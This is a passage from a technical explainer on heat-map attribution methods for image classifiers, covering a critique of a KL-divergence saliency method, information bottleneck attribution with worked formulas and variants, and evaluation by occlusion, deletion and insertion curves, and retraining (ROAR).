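Babiker and Goebel may have intended something closer to Grad-CAM, which their introduction describes as passing a gradient back to a layer of feature maps. A program could do the same with z by continuing the backward pass from the scores to conv5_3 and averaging the slopes within each feature map. That would give one weight for each of the 512 feature maps, and the formula would become E = Σᵢ xᵢ · |αᵢ|, with a single sum. Both the new weights and the single sum are necessary. If the program kept the double loop with the 512 weights, the sum would still split into two factors and the label would still cancel.

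The repaired formula would also have faults. The mean of the 512 average slopes need not be zero, so standardising shifts the weights. For example, three feature maps with average slopes of 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, which gives absolute weights of 1.22, 0 and 1.22. The feature map with no effect on the divergence gets the same weight as the one with the strongest effect, and the one in between gets none. Taking absolute values also mixes evidence for the label with evidence against it, so a cat and a dog in one photo could both light up for "cat".

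The t-SNE similarities would also remain a weak point. When the label changes from "racket" to "ballplayer", the label's similarities change only for pairs that include one of those two classes, so just two of the 999 terms change in the gradient of any other class. A simpler repair is to drop t-SNE, start the backward pass from p − y, average the slopes as in Grad-CAM and keep their signs. This would no longer be Babiker and Goebel's method, but it would match their description of a divergence between the label and the output.

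Code could show which version Babiker and Goebel ran, but the paper doesn't link to any, and the news on Babiker's web page, which runs from 2021 to April 2026, doesn't mention a release. His later research moved away from image classifiers. In *Deep Interpretable Modelling*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Babiker (2023) builds neural networks for language that explain their own output. The 2017 paper had already named text as the field he and Goebel most wanted to try next.

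Anyone with an implementation can check in minutes whether the label affects the map, by computing it twice for the same photo and network, once with the label "racket" and once with "ballplayer", and subtracting one normalised map from the other. If the difference is zero everywhere, apart from rounding, the label has no effect. The next check is to compare the map with the plain sum of the feature maps. A nonzero difference between the two labels' maps would show only that the label enters the computation, not that the map marks the right evidence, as the faults of the repaired formula make clear.

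The published pictures can't replace this test, because Babiker and Goebel list a single label for each photo.

### The evidence in the 2017 paper

Babiker and Goebel applied the method to a pre-trained VGG-16 and show maps for six photos from COCO, which the network labelled "park bench", "street sign", "racket", "cockatoo", "traffic light" and "chihuahua". They also show their maps beside those from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM for three randomly chosen photos, one labelled "street sign" and two labelled "racket". They report no measurements for either set, such as a localisation score, a test that removes the marked region, or a count of how often the maps agree. They call their results preliminary, and the maps are best read as illustrations.

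The source of the true labels in these examples is also unclear. The algorithm requires a true label from the same 1,000 classes as the network's output, but COCO's labels are broader, such as "bird" and "dog", and include neither "cockatoo" nor "chihuahua". Babiker and Goebel either labelled the photos themselves or used the network's prediction as the label. The choice makes no difference to the map with the formula as printed, but with a repaired formula, using the prediction would prevent the map from comparing a wrong answer with the right one.

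Another experiment compares VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network with five convolutional layers. VGG-16's maps mark a smaller area, and Babiker and Goebel conclude that "the better the accuracy the better the visualization interpretation". The evidence for this is thin, because it is a single comparison between networks that also differ in depth, filter sizes and number of feature maps. If the maps are sums of feature maps, the size of the bright area depends on how widely the filters of one layer respond to a photo, and any of these differences could change that.

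A smaller bright area does not make an explanation better either. A faithful map of Birchfield's classifier of cats and cars, for example, would mark only the small white square. The claim also confuses the quality of a network with the quality of its explanation. A good map of a poor classifier should show poor reasons, which makes such maps useful for debugging. Selvaraju and colleagues instead used the same two networks to test whether people could pick out the better one from its maps.

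Testing the claim properly would take many networks of the same design, saved at different stages of training so that they differ mainly in accuracy. Each map would have to be scored on how faithfully it reflects its own network. A score based on how well the map covers the object would favour accurate networks because they are more likely to use the object, even if their maps were no more faithful.

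### Deep Visual Explanation

The companion method from the same year, Deep Visual Explanation (DVE), has a similar name but works differently. The survey *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019) describes it as inspired by CAM and Grad-CAM. DVE finds the important areas of a photo by considering activations at high and low spatial scales in Fourier space.

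A Fourier transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. Slow waves capture broad patches, and fast waves capture sharp changes between neighbouring cells. A filter keeps some waves and weakens others. For example, a strip of four cells might hold the values 6, 2, 2 and 2. Its slowest wave is flat, with the average value of 3 in every cell. A filter that removes this wave leaves 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the peak in the first cell stands out. On a 14×14 grid, the fastest wave alternates from one cell to the next and repeats every 32 pixels of the photo, so filtering can sharpen a region map but can't add the fine detail of a pixel map.

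The filtering uses only the feature maps, which are the same whether someone asks about "racket" or "ballplayer". The class would have to enter somewhere else, for instance as a weight on each feature map, but Buhrmester and colleagues mention no such weight. Without one, the two corners in the earlier example are again equally bright if the method applies the same filter to both feature maps and adds the results. This is because the second feature map is the first one shifted by a row and a column, and a Fourier filter treats a pattern the same way wherever it lies. The label-swapping test also works for DVE.

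The literature has since confused the two methods. Buhrmester and colleagues write that DVE uses KL divergence, and their table of methods cites the KL paper under the name DVE. Their six examples of DVE have the same six labels as the photos in the KL paper. The journal version, by Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2021), keeps the entry in its table. The survey also repeats the claim that DVE highlights "the most discriminative region" without testing it. Readers who meet either method in a survey will therefore need to check the original papers to see which formula is meant.

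The companion paper on DVE includes a blur test and an example with skin lesions. Blurring the region a map marks and checking that the class score falls is a sensible test, but the score has to fall more than it does when another region of the same size is blurred. Even then, a map that ignores the class can pass, because in a photo with one main object the strongest activations usually lie on that object, and blurring it will lower the score whichever method found it.

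Skin lesions make this problem worse. The lesion is usually the only object in the photo, and the evidence for "malignant" and for "benign" lies within the same patch of skin. A doctor would expect the map to mark the lesion, but a plain sum of feature maps could do that too. To help with a diagnosis, the maps for "malignant" and "benign" would have to differ, for example with the first marking an irregular border and the second an even patch of colour.

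## Measuring a region's contribution in bits

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which Schulz, Sixt and colleagues introduced in *Restricting the Flow* (2020), replaces the values in one layer with random noise until the network can only just keep its answer. The score of a location is the amount of information, in bits, that still gets through the noise. This score is a KL divergence, and the map shows it directly, whereas in Babiker and Goebel's 2017 method the KL divergence cancels out of the finished map.

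### Adding noise to a layer

On VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues add the noise at conv4_1, which has 512 feature maps of 28×28 cells, or k = 401,408 values for each photo.

1. Run many photos through the unchanged network, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each value. *IBA.pytorch*, the researchers' own software, uses 10,000 photos by default.
2. Run the photo that needs explaining through the network up to conv4_1. Give each value R a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and replace R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with that value's μ and σ.
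3. Run the rest of the network on the noisy values, and compute the loss L = L_CE + β · L_I. L_CE is the classification loss, −ln p for the target class. L_I is the information that gets through the noise, added up over all k values.
4. Change the mask to reduce the loss, leaving the network's weights alone. Schulz and colleagues take ten steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 1. Each step uses ten copies of the photo with different noise, so one map takes 100 copies.
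5. Compute the KL divergence for each value, add up the 512 divergences at each cell, convert the sum to bits and enlarge the 28×28 grid to the size of the photo.

When λ = 1 a value passes unchanged, and when λ = 0 only noise remains. The noise removes information, like the black or blurred patches used to delete parts of a photo. It has the same mean and spread as the values it replaces, so the later layers get inputs of about the usual size.

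At the start, every λ is 0.993, so the photo is almost intact. At each step, the program blurs the mask slightly with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one cell. Without this smoothing, the mask can settle into a grid pattern, because pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions don't use parts of their input.

The factor β weights the information loss L_I against the classification loss. L_I is a sum over k = 401,408 values and is far larger than the classification loss, so Schulz and colleagues set β to 10/k, or about 0.000025. This is the same as multiplying the average information per value by 10. *IBA.pytorch* uses the average, so the equivalent setting there is 10, and entering 10/k makes the penalty 401,408 times too weak.

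The classification loss saturates when the network is certain, but this does little harm here because the penalty then adds noise, almost unopposed, until the target's probability starts to fall.

### The information in one value

The divergence for one value compares the distribution of Z for this photo with the distribution of pure noise. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

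KL = ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / (2s₂²) − ½.

Standardising the value first, as r = (R − μ)/σ, makes the algebra short. Pure noise then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given photo r is a fixed number, so the noisy value λr + (1 − λ)ε has mean λr and standard deviation 1 − λ. Putting these into the formula gives −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)/2 − ½, or

KL = ½ [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − ln((1 − λ)²)] nats.

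For a value two standard deviations above its mean (r = 2) and λ = 0.5, the terms sum to 0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.386 = 1.636. Half of that is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. With λ = 0, the terms sum to 1 + 0 − 1 − 0, which is 0 bits whatever the photo contains.

| λ | r = 0 (bits) | r = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |

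An average value (r = 0) still contributes bits, because reduced noise reveals that the value is close to average. The number of bits grows without limit as λ approaches 1, since an exact number with endless decimal places would carry unlimited information. The table also shows that the score at each location depends on both the noise level and how unusual the value is. Sarpong and Commey use a common shorthand when they describe the noise level as the attribution.

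### Bits passed on and bits about the label

In a photo of monkeys used as an example by Schulz and colleagues, the faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none. A conv4_1 cell covers 8×8 pixels on the enlarged map, so 3 bits per pixel is 192 bits per cell. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes at most about 10 bits, so most of the 192 must describe details of the features that don't affect the label. The map measures how much of the layer's content the network receives at each place, not how much each place reveals about the class.

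Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, instead measure information in the output by comparing the classifier's probabilities with and without each part of the input. One of their two maps uses pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability with the region to its probability without it. If covering a region lowers the probability of "racket" from 0.9 to 0.5, the region supports "racket" by log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. These scores refer directly to the label, but, as with other methods that cover parts of the image, they depend on what replaces the covered region.

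### Why the score is an upper bound

The quantity that the method tries to limit is the mutual information I[R, Z], which is how much the noisy values reveal about the original ones. It equals the average, over all photos, of KL(P(Z|R)‖P(Z)). Here P(Z|R) is the distribution of the noisy values for one photo, and P(Z) is their distribution over all photos together. Nobody can compute P(Z) exactly, so Schulz and colleagues use the distribution of the pure noise, Q(Z), in its place. The effect of the swap is

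average of KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)) = I[R, Z] + KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

The last term is a KL divergence and can't be negative, so the computed figure is never too low. It is too high if the values are not normally distributed or not independent. If two filters always respond identically, for example, the method counts the information from both in full, although the second adds less than the first.

The bound applies only to the average over photos. The score on a single photo's map is one term of that average, so 3 bits at a monkey's face is an estimate for that photo, not a proven upper bound.

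### What a score of zero guarantees

By the formula, a value's divergence is zero only if its λ is zero. A cell with a score of zero has therefore passed on only noise in all 512 feature maps. If the network still gives the target class a high probability, that cell was unnecessary for the decision. This guarantee covers all the zero-scored cells together, because the noise replaces them all at once. Grad-CAM gives no such guarantee for the dark areas of its maps.

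The guarantee means that the rest of the photo is sufficient for the label, but the unaltered network may still use a region that scores zero. For example, a player's arm might raise the "racket" logit even though the racket alone is enough for the label.

The guarantee applies only to cells. Each conv4_1 cell depends on a 60×60-pixel window, so information from a dark part of the photo can still reach the network through a bright cell nearby.

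Scores also tend to be close to zero rather than exactly zero. Schulz and colleagues extend the guarantee to such regions, but small scores add up. A region of 5,000 pixels with 0.01 bits each passes on 50 bits, several times the number needed to identify a class. A user can check a dark region by replacing all its cells with noise, leaving the others unchanged, and running the network again.

Finally, the optimisation fits the mask to the target class, so it also removes evidence against that class. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of photos correctly without the mask and 98.4% with it, so some pattern of noise produced the right answer for most of the photos that the network had got wrong. A map made with the true label as the target could show the region that caused the mistake as dark. A map meant to explain a wrong answer has to use the class that the network predicted as its target.

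### Choosing β and the layer

Raising β increases the penalty on information, so less of it gets through. The table gives Schulz and colleagues' results on ResNet-50. The readout version trains a second network to predict the mask.

| β | Average information per value, fitted mask | Top-1 accuracy, fitted mask | Average information per value, readout | Top-1 accuracy, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
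| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100.0% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

From 0.1/k to 1/k, the map's pattern changes little, but the amount of information roughly halves. At 100/k, the noise starts to destroy evidence that the network needs. At 1,000/k and above, the noise destroys everything, and the map is uniform.

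Two maps are comparable in bits only if they use the same β. In the table, the same network with a fitted mask passes on 13 times as much information at β = 1/k as at β = 100/k, which weakens Schulz and colleagues' claim that bits are an absolute scale for comparing photos, regions and networks. Even at the same β, comparisons between networks or layers are doubtful, because the upper bound can be looser in one than in another.

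Late layers have fewer cells, so their maps are blurrier. But in early layers the values depart further from the independent normal distribution that the method assumes, so the method overestimates the information more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show this with a photo of a broom in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. As they moved the bottleneck from conv4_1 to conv1_1 in VGG-16, the information spread evenly over the photo and the broom faded in the heat map.

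The evidence a map marks can also depend on the layer. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied IBA to a vision transformer one layer at a time. On one photo, an early layer's map marked the person holding a racket, and maps from deeper layers focused increasingly on the racket. When they judged the maps for each photo by adding and removing pixels, no layer gave the best map much more often than the others.

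Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, applied IBA to deepfake video detectors and chose the layer by eye. They compared maps from several layers and picked an early block because its maps were the clearest and most detailed, though a clear map does not necessarily show what the detector relied on.

### Different maps from the same photo

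The noise is random, so two runs on the same photo give different maps. Schulz and colleagues call the variation slight, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider it a more serious fault. They argue in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* that the noise leaves the optimisation with many local optima. Computing the map several times with different noise shows which details are stable.

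A bigger problem is that if a photo shows several objects of the same class, the mask may discard some of them, as Schulz and colleagues warn. The formula suggests when this should happen. For values with r = 2, passing two at λ = 0.5 takes 2.36 bits, and passing one at λ = 0.9 takes 4.94. Keeping two rackets at reduced strength therefore takes fewer bits if the later layers add up weak evidence from both, but if those layers need one clear response, it takes fewer bits to keep one racket and replace the other with noise.

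In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) used IBA to find lung damage from COVID-19 in CT scans. Four doctors compared its maps with Grad-CAM's on 30 scans and preferred IBA's in most cases. But Demir and colleagues also found that IBA tends to mark too small an area, which can hide disease, and they blame its information penalty. The severity of COVID-19 depends on how much of the lung is affected, so an estimate based on these maps could be too low.

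Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, changed the optimisation to find all the evidence. In their Inverse IBA, the classification loss uses the opposite mask, λε + (1 − λ)R, so a high λ removes a value. The optimisation minimises β · L_I minus this classification loss. It therefore looks for the smallest marked area whose removal makes the network fail, which has to include every region that could support the class. Inverse IBA corresponds to Dabkowski and Gal's smallest destroying region, and ordinary IBA to their smallest sufficient region.

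On one chest X-ray, doctors had scored six regions of the lungs for COVID-19 severity. Ordinary IBA marked two regions that scored 3, which were enough for the network to reach its answer. Inverse IBA marked every region that scored 3 and one that scored 1. But more complete maps don't always match doctors' markings better. On a different set of chest X-rays, the average overlap with the doctors' boxes was 0.088 for Inverse IBA and 0.114 for ordinary IBA.

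### Fitting a mask or training a network to predict it

Fitting a new mask for every photo is slow. Schulz and colleagues' alternative, the readout bottleneck, is a small three-layer network that predicts the mask from feature maps at several depths of the classifier. They train it on ImageNet's training photos with the same loss. After that, a new photo needs only one forward pass through the classifier to collect the feature maps and one run of the small network.

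They still recommend the fitted mask because it did better in their tests and needs only the mean and variance of each value, not a training run. It beat ten other methods in five of six comparisons, though they had tuned its settings on one of the tests. Solopova and colleagues tried both versions on a deepfake detector and found the trained version's maps less clear and less consistent.

Besides being faster, the trained version predicts the mask from the photo's features without being given the label, so it can't fit the noise to a chosen answer. This makes its accuracy in the table a fairer indication of how much the network can do with so little information. But without a label as input, it can't produce a map of "ballplayer" for a photo that the network labels "racket". It is also an additional model that someone has to validate, a point Sarpong and Commey make about Dabkowski and Gal's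 trained mask predictor.

### From layers to pixels

Later methods keep the noisy bottleneck but move it, copy it or change what it has to preserve. Zhang and colleagues' InputIBA applies the bottleneck to the pixels. It first runs ordinary IBA at conv4_1, then trains a generative network to find noise for the photo that produces the same distribution of values at that layer. A final optimisation of 60 steps finds a mask Λ for the pixels, using the noisy photo instead of pure noise as its reference.

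If λ_G is the share of a pixel that the noisy photo preserves, the divergence for that pixel becomes

KL = ln((1 − λ_G Λ)/(1 − Λ)) + ((1 − Λ)² + r²(Λ − λ_G Λ)²) / (2(1 − λ_G Λ)²) − ½.

With λ_G = 0 this is the formula for ordinary IBA. With λ_G = 1 it is zero for every Λ, so even a pixel that the deep features rely on can have a divergence of zero. InputIBA therefore displays the mask itself, with values from 0 to 1, instead of bits. The maps are much sharper, but each takes 24 seconds to compute for a VGG-16 on a good graphics card of the time.

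Khakzar and colleagues get finer maps with a simpler method. They compute ordinary heat maps at several layers, convert each to a binary map, and keep only the places marked in all of them. On the chest X-rays, this raised the average overlap with the doctors' boxes from 0.114 to 0.189.

CoIBA, by Hong and colleagues, puts a bottleneck in many layers of a vision transformer at once. Each image patch has one λ shared across these layers, so the optimisation can remove a patch only if it is dispensable in every one of them. All the features of a patch also share this λ, whereas ordinary IBA gives each feature its own. When Hong and colleagues inserted and deleted pixels in the order of their scores, CoIBA did better than IBA on all ten transformers tested. Jiang, Tang and colleagues had earlier adapted IBA to text transformers in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*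 (2020).

### Images with captions instead of labels

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has no fixed list of classes. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) therefore replaces the classification loss with the similarity between the noisy image and its caption. The method, M2IB, finds the parts of the image that the match depends on. The same procedure applied to the caption finds the important words.

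Zhu and colleagues object that M2IB, like IBA, is random and sensitive to β, and that a KL divergence can't be negative, so the map can't mark evidence against a match. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face although the text is about a dog. Their method scales all of a layer's values by a single number and lets the noise shrink to zero, so the result is the same on every run. But the limit on information in their theory has the noise variance in its denominator, so it grows without bound as the noise disappears. The scores can't be in bits, and the original guarantee no longer applies without noise.

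The newest method in this line handles captions that don't match the image. A bottleneck has to preserve the match with the caption even if the caption describes something else, so it marks parts of the image unrelated to the text. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call these forced explanations. They train a small branch to estimate how unreliable each image-caption pair is, and divide the matching term by that estimate. For an unreliable pair, the penalty on information dominates and the map goes nearly blank.

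Ordinary IBA has the same weakness on a classifier, as the jump from 76.0% to 98.4% on ResNet-50 shows. When its target is a wrong label, it often finds noise that produces that label, and the map doesn't show this. The network's probability for the target without noise belongs next to the map, as it does for Grad-CAM.

Other researchers build the bottleneck into the classifier during training. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) does this because a post-hoc map can show only the spatial evidence the classifier has encoded, which may be spread over the background. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits the information a vision transformer's attention layers can pass between patches. Like CAM, both approaches explain a new network rather than a VGG-16 already in use.

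## Testing a map by removing parts of the image

Information bottleneck attribution replaces evidence inside the network with noise. Removing evidence from the photo itself is simpler because it requires only the photo and the classifier's output. This can produce a heat map, or test one from another method by covering the region the map marks and checking whether the classifier's score falls.

### Occlusion

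Zeiler and Fergus introduced the simplest version of this test, occlusion, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square over a photo and recorded the classifier's output at each position to find out whether the classifier had located the object or relied on its surroundings.

Suppose VGG-16 gives "racket" a probability of 0.90 on the full photo and 0.60 when the square covers the strings. The drop of 0.30 is the score for that position. If the probability rises when the square covers the player's face, the face gets a negative score, meaning it counted against "racket".

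The user has to choose the size of the square that covers part of the image, and what to fill it with. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used squares of 64×64 pixels and moved them 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs of the network per photo. Schulz and colleagues used 8×8 and 14×14. In a photo of a hand holding a racket, a small square leaves most of the racket visible, so the score may hardly change, but a large one covers the racket and the hand together and can't show which of them affected the score.

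Occlusion also covers only one place at a time. If a photo shows two rackets and either is enough for the label, covering one barely changes the classifier's output, so both get low scores on the map.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" nevertheless used occlusion maps as its reference for faithfulness. It reports the rank correlation between each method's map and the occlusion map, averaged over 2,510 photos from PASCAL VOC 2007. A correlation of 1 means the regions have the same order in both maps, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The averages were 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, all of which are weak correlations.

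### Prediction difference analysis

The network may treat a grey square covering part of the image as evidence. Prediction difference analysis instead fills the region with plausible content. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) applied this method to VGG-16 in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*.

1. Take a patch of 10×10 pixels and a 14×14 window that contains it.
2. Draw ten replacements for the patch from a normal distribution, given the other pixels in the window.
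3. Run the network on the ten altered photos and average the probability p of the target class.
4. Compute the odds, p/(1 − p), for the original photo and for this average. The patch's score is the difference between their base-2 logarithms.
5. Repeat this for every position of the patch, and give each pixel the average score of the patches that contain it.

If the probability of "racket" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 gives 3.46 bits, although the probability changes much less. Using odds therefore keeps small changes in probability visible when the network is nearly certain.

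On a photo of a hot-air balloon, VGG-16's map marked the basket as by far the most important region. The network's second guess was "parachute", and Zintgraf and colleagues presume it had learned to tell the two apart by the square basket, which is where a parachute would have a person.

With a realistic fill, a patch gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. The middle of a plain red balloon would get a low score even if the network used it, because the replacements would look almost the same as the original.

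The method is also slow. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 70 minutes per photo on VGG-16. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, report that it takes about half a million runs of the network, or 172 minutes on their graphics card. They made the method up to ten times faster by averaging inside the network instead of over its outputs. They also object that a normal distribution is a poor model of natural images and that a small window leaves out the rest of the photo.

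### RISE and learned masks

RISE hides many parts of the photo at once. For VGG-16, Petsiuk and colleagues make 4,000 random masks. Each mask starts as a 7×7 grid in which every cell is on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly, shift it by a random number of pixels and multiply the photo by it. The heat map is the average of the masks, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to the target class for each masked photo. A pixel scores high if that probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible.

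In the example with two rackets, some masks hide both, so RISE can find evidence that occlusion misses. In a photo of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training photos contained few black sheep. The map contains some random noise, because 4,000 masks are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

Fong and Vedaldi's deletion maps use an optimiser to adjust a mask until it finds the region with the largest effect on the score. This takes fewer runs than random sampling, but the resulting mask can exploit a quirk of the network.

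### Deletion and insertion curves

Removing parts of an image can test a map made by another method if the map sets the order of removal. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, the user removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the probability of the target class after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a good map gives a small area. In the insertion test, the user starts with an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

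Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the deletion and insertion tests. In deletion, they set pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from the rest of the image. They start insertion from a blurred copy of the photo, because a sharp-edged region on a plain background can look like an object. For example, the network might classify an oval region as "balloon".

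Other researchers call deletion most-relevant-first removal (MoRF). Its counterpart, least-relevant-first removal (LeRF), starts with the lowest-scored regions, so with a good map the probability stays high for as long as possible. With the same fill, LeRF and insertion produce the same images in reverse order, so the areas under their curves are equal.

Suppose a photo consists of five equal tiles and a map ranks them from A to E. VGG-16 gives "racket" a probability of 0.80 on the full photo and 0 when all five tiles are grey. Dividing each probability by 0.80 makes the curve run from 1 to 0.

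| Tiles removed | Probability, A first | Scaled | Probability, E first | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each step covers a fifth of the photo, so the area under the curve for each step is 0.2 times the average of the scaled values at its two ends. The area under the MoRF curve is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.025) = 0.27. The area under the LeRF curve is 0.2 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.76.

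The area between the curves is 0.76 − 0.27 = 0.49, which is the degradation score that Schulz and colleagues use. A random order scores zero on average, because reversing it gives another random order. A map that ranked the five tiles in the reverse order would score −0.49.

The most-relevant-first (MoRF) curve favours tiles whose loss disrupts the network quickly, while the least-relevant-first (LeRF) curve favours tiles that are sufficient for the label. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the first altered photos stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts from a very different image.

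Both tests use only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or squaring every positive score, leaves the curves unchanged. The tests therefore can't check whether the bits in a bottleneck map or the contributions in a HiResCAM map have the right size.

On VGG-16, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.098 for RISE, 0.109 for Grad-CAM and 0.116 for occlusion, and insertion scores of 0.666, 0.615 and 0.592 respectively. They give no score for a random order, so the results rank the methods but don't show how much of each drop would happen regardless of the order in which pixels are removed.

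*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to draw maps that score well on the deletion and insertion tests. The network needs one forward pass per photo, but because it is trained to score well on those two tests, users need other evidence that its maps are faithful.

### Eleven methods on VGG-16

Schulz and colleagues compared their bottleneck method with ten others. To compute the degradation score, they divided each ImageNet validation photo into tiles and ranked the tiles by the sum of the map's scores in each. They then replaced the tiles one by one with a constant value, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest.

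They also tested localisation on 11,849 photos with small objects. The score is the share of the map's n highest-scored pixels that fall inside the hand-drawn box around the object, where n is the number of pixels in the box. The table lists most of their results for VGG-16, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Degradation, 8×8 tiles | Degradation, 14×14 tiles | Bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|
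| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.312 |
| Occlusion, 14×14 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.358 |
| Input gradients, signed | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.276 |
| Input gradients, absolute | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP, ε = 5 | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.441 |
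| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| Bottleneck, trained readout | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.437 |
| Bottleneck, fitted mask (β = 10/k) | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

The fitted bottleneck comes first in all three columns, but the people who ran the test invented the method. They also chose its layer, β and other settings by searching for the best degradation score, while the other methods kept the settings their inventors had suggested. The lead of 0.027 over Guided Grad-CAM with 8×8 tiles is small enough that this tuning could explain it. They did not tune for the bounding-box column, where the lead is much larger, but that column measures only localisation.

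Occlusion with 8×8 squares gets only 0.267 in a test that removes 8×8 tiles, which is surprising because its scores directly measure the effect of removing one such tile. Schulz and colleagues also covered random sets of tiles and checked whether the sum of the tiles' scores predicted the drop in the logit. For small sets, 8×8 occlusion predicted it perfectly.

Photos contain redundant evidence, so the effect of removing ten tiles together is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Occluding one tile at a time is therefore a poor reference for the effect of removing a whole region, and Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 with occlusion is weak evidence for or against Grad-CAM.

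### Damage and missing evidence

A photo with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training set. The score may fall because the removed pixels contained evidence for the class, or because the network handles such altered images poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photo with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photos to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the first drop came from the photos' unfamiliar look rather than lost information.

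### Removing pixels and retraining

Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), gives the network a chance to get used to the damage.

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test photo.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels in each photo with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each copy, five times over.
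4. Measure the accuracy on the damaged test photos. A good map makes it fall quickly.

Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels in a random order, at every level of removal on three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Plain SmoothGrad was no better than the random order either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squared gradients over the noisy copies of the image and one that takes the variance of the gradients, beat the random order by a wide margin.

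ROAR requires too much computation for most users. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Zhang and colleagues could run it only on the tiny photos of CIFAR-10.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one that the map explains. If the original VGG-16 used only the strings of a racket, a faithful map marks the strings. A new network trained on images without the strings can learn to use the handle or the tennis court instead. Its accuracy then hardly drops, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a good map can score badly until all the redundant evidence has been removed. A bad ROAR score is therefore weaker evidence against a map than a good score is for it.

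### What the shape of the hole gives away

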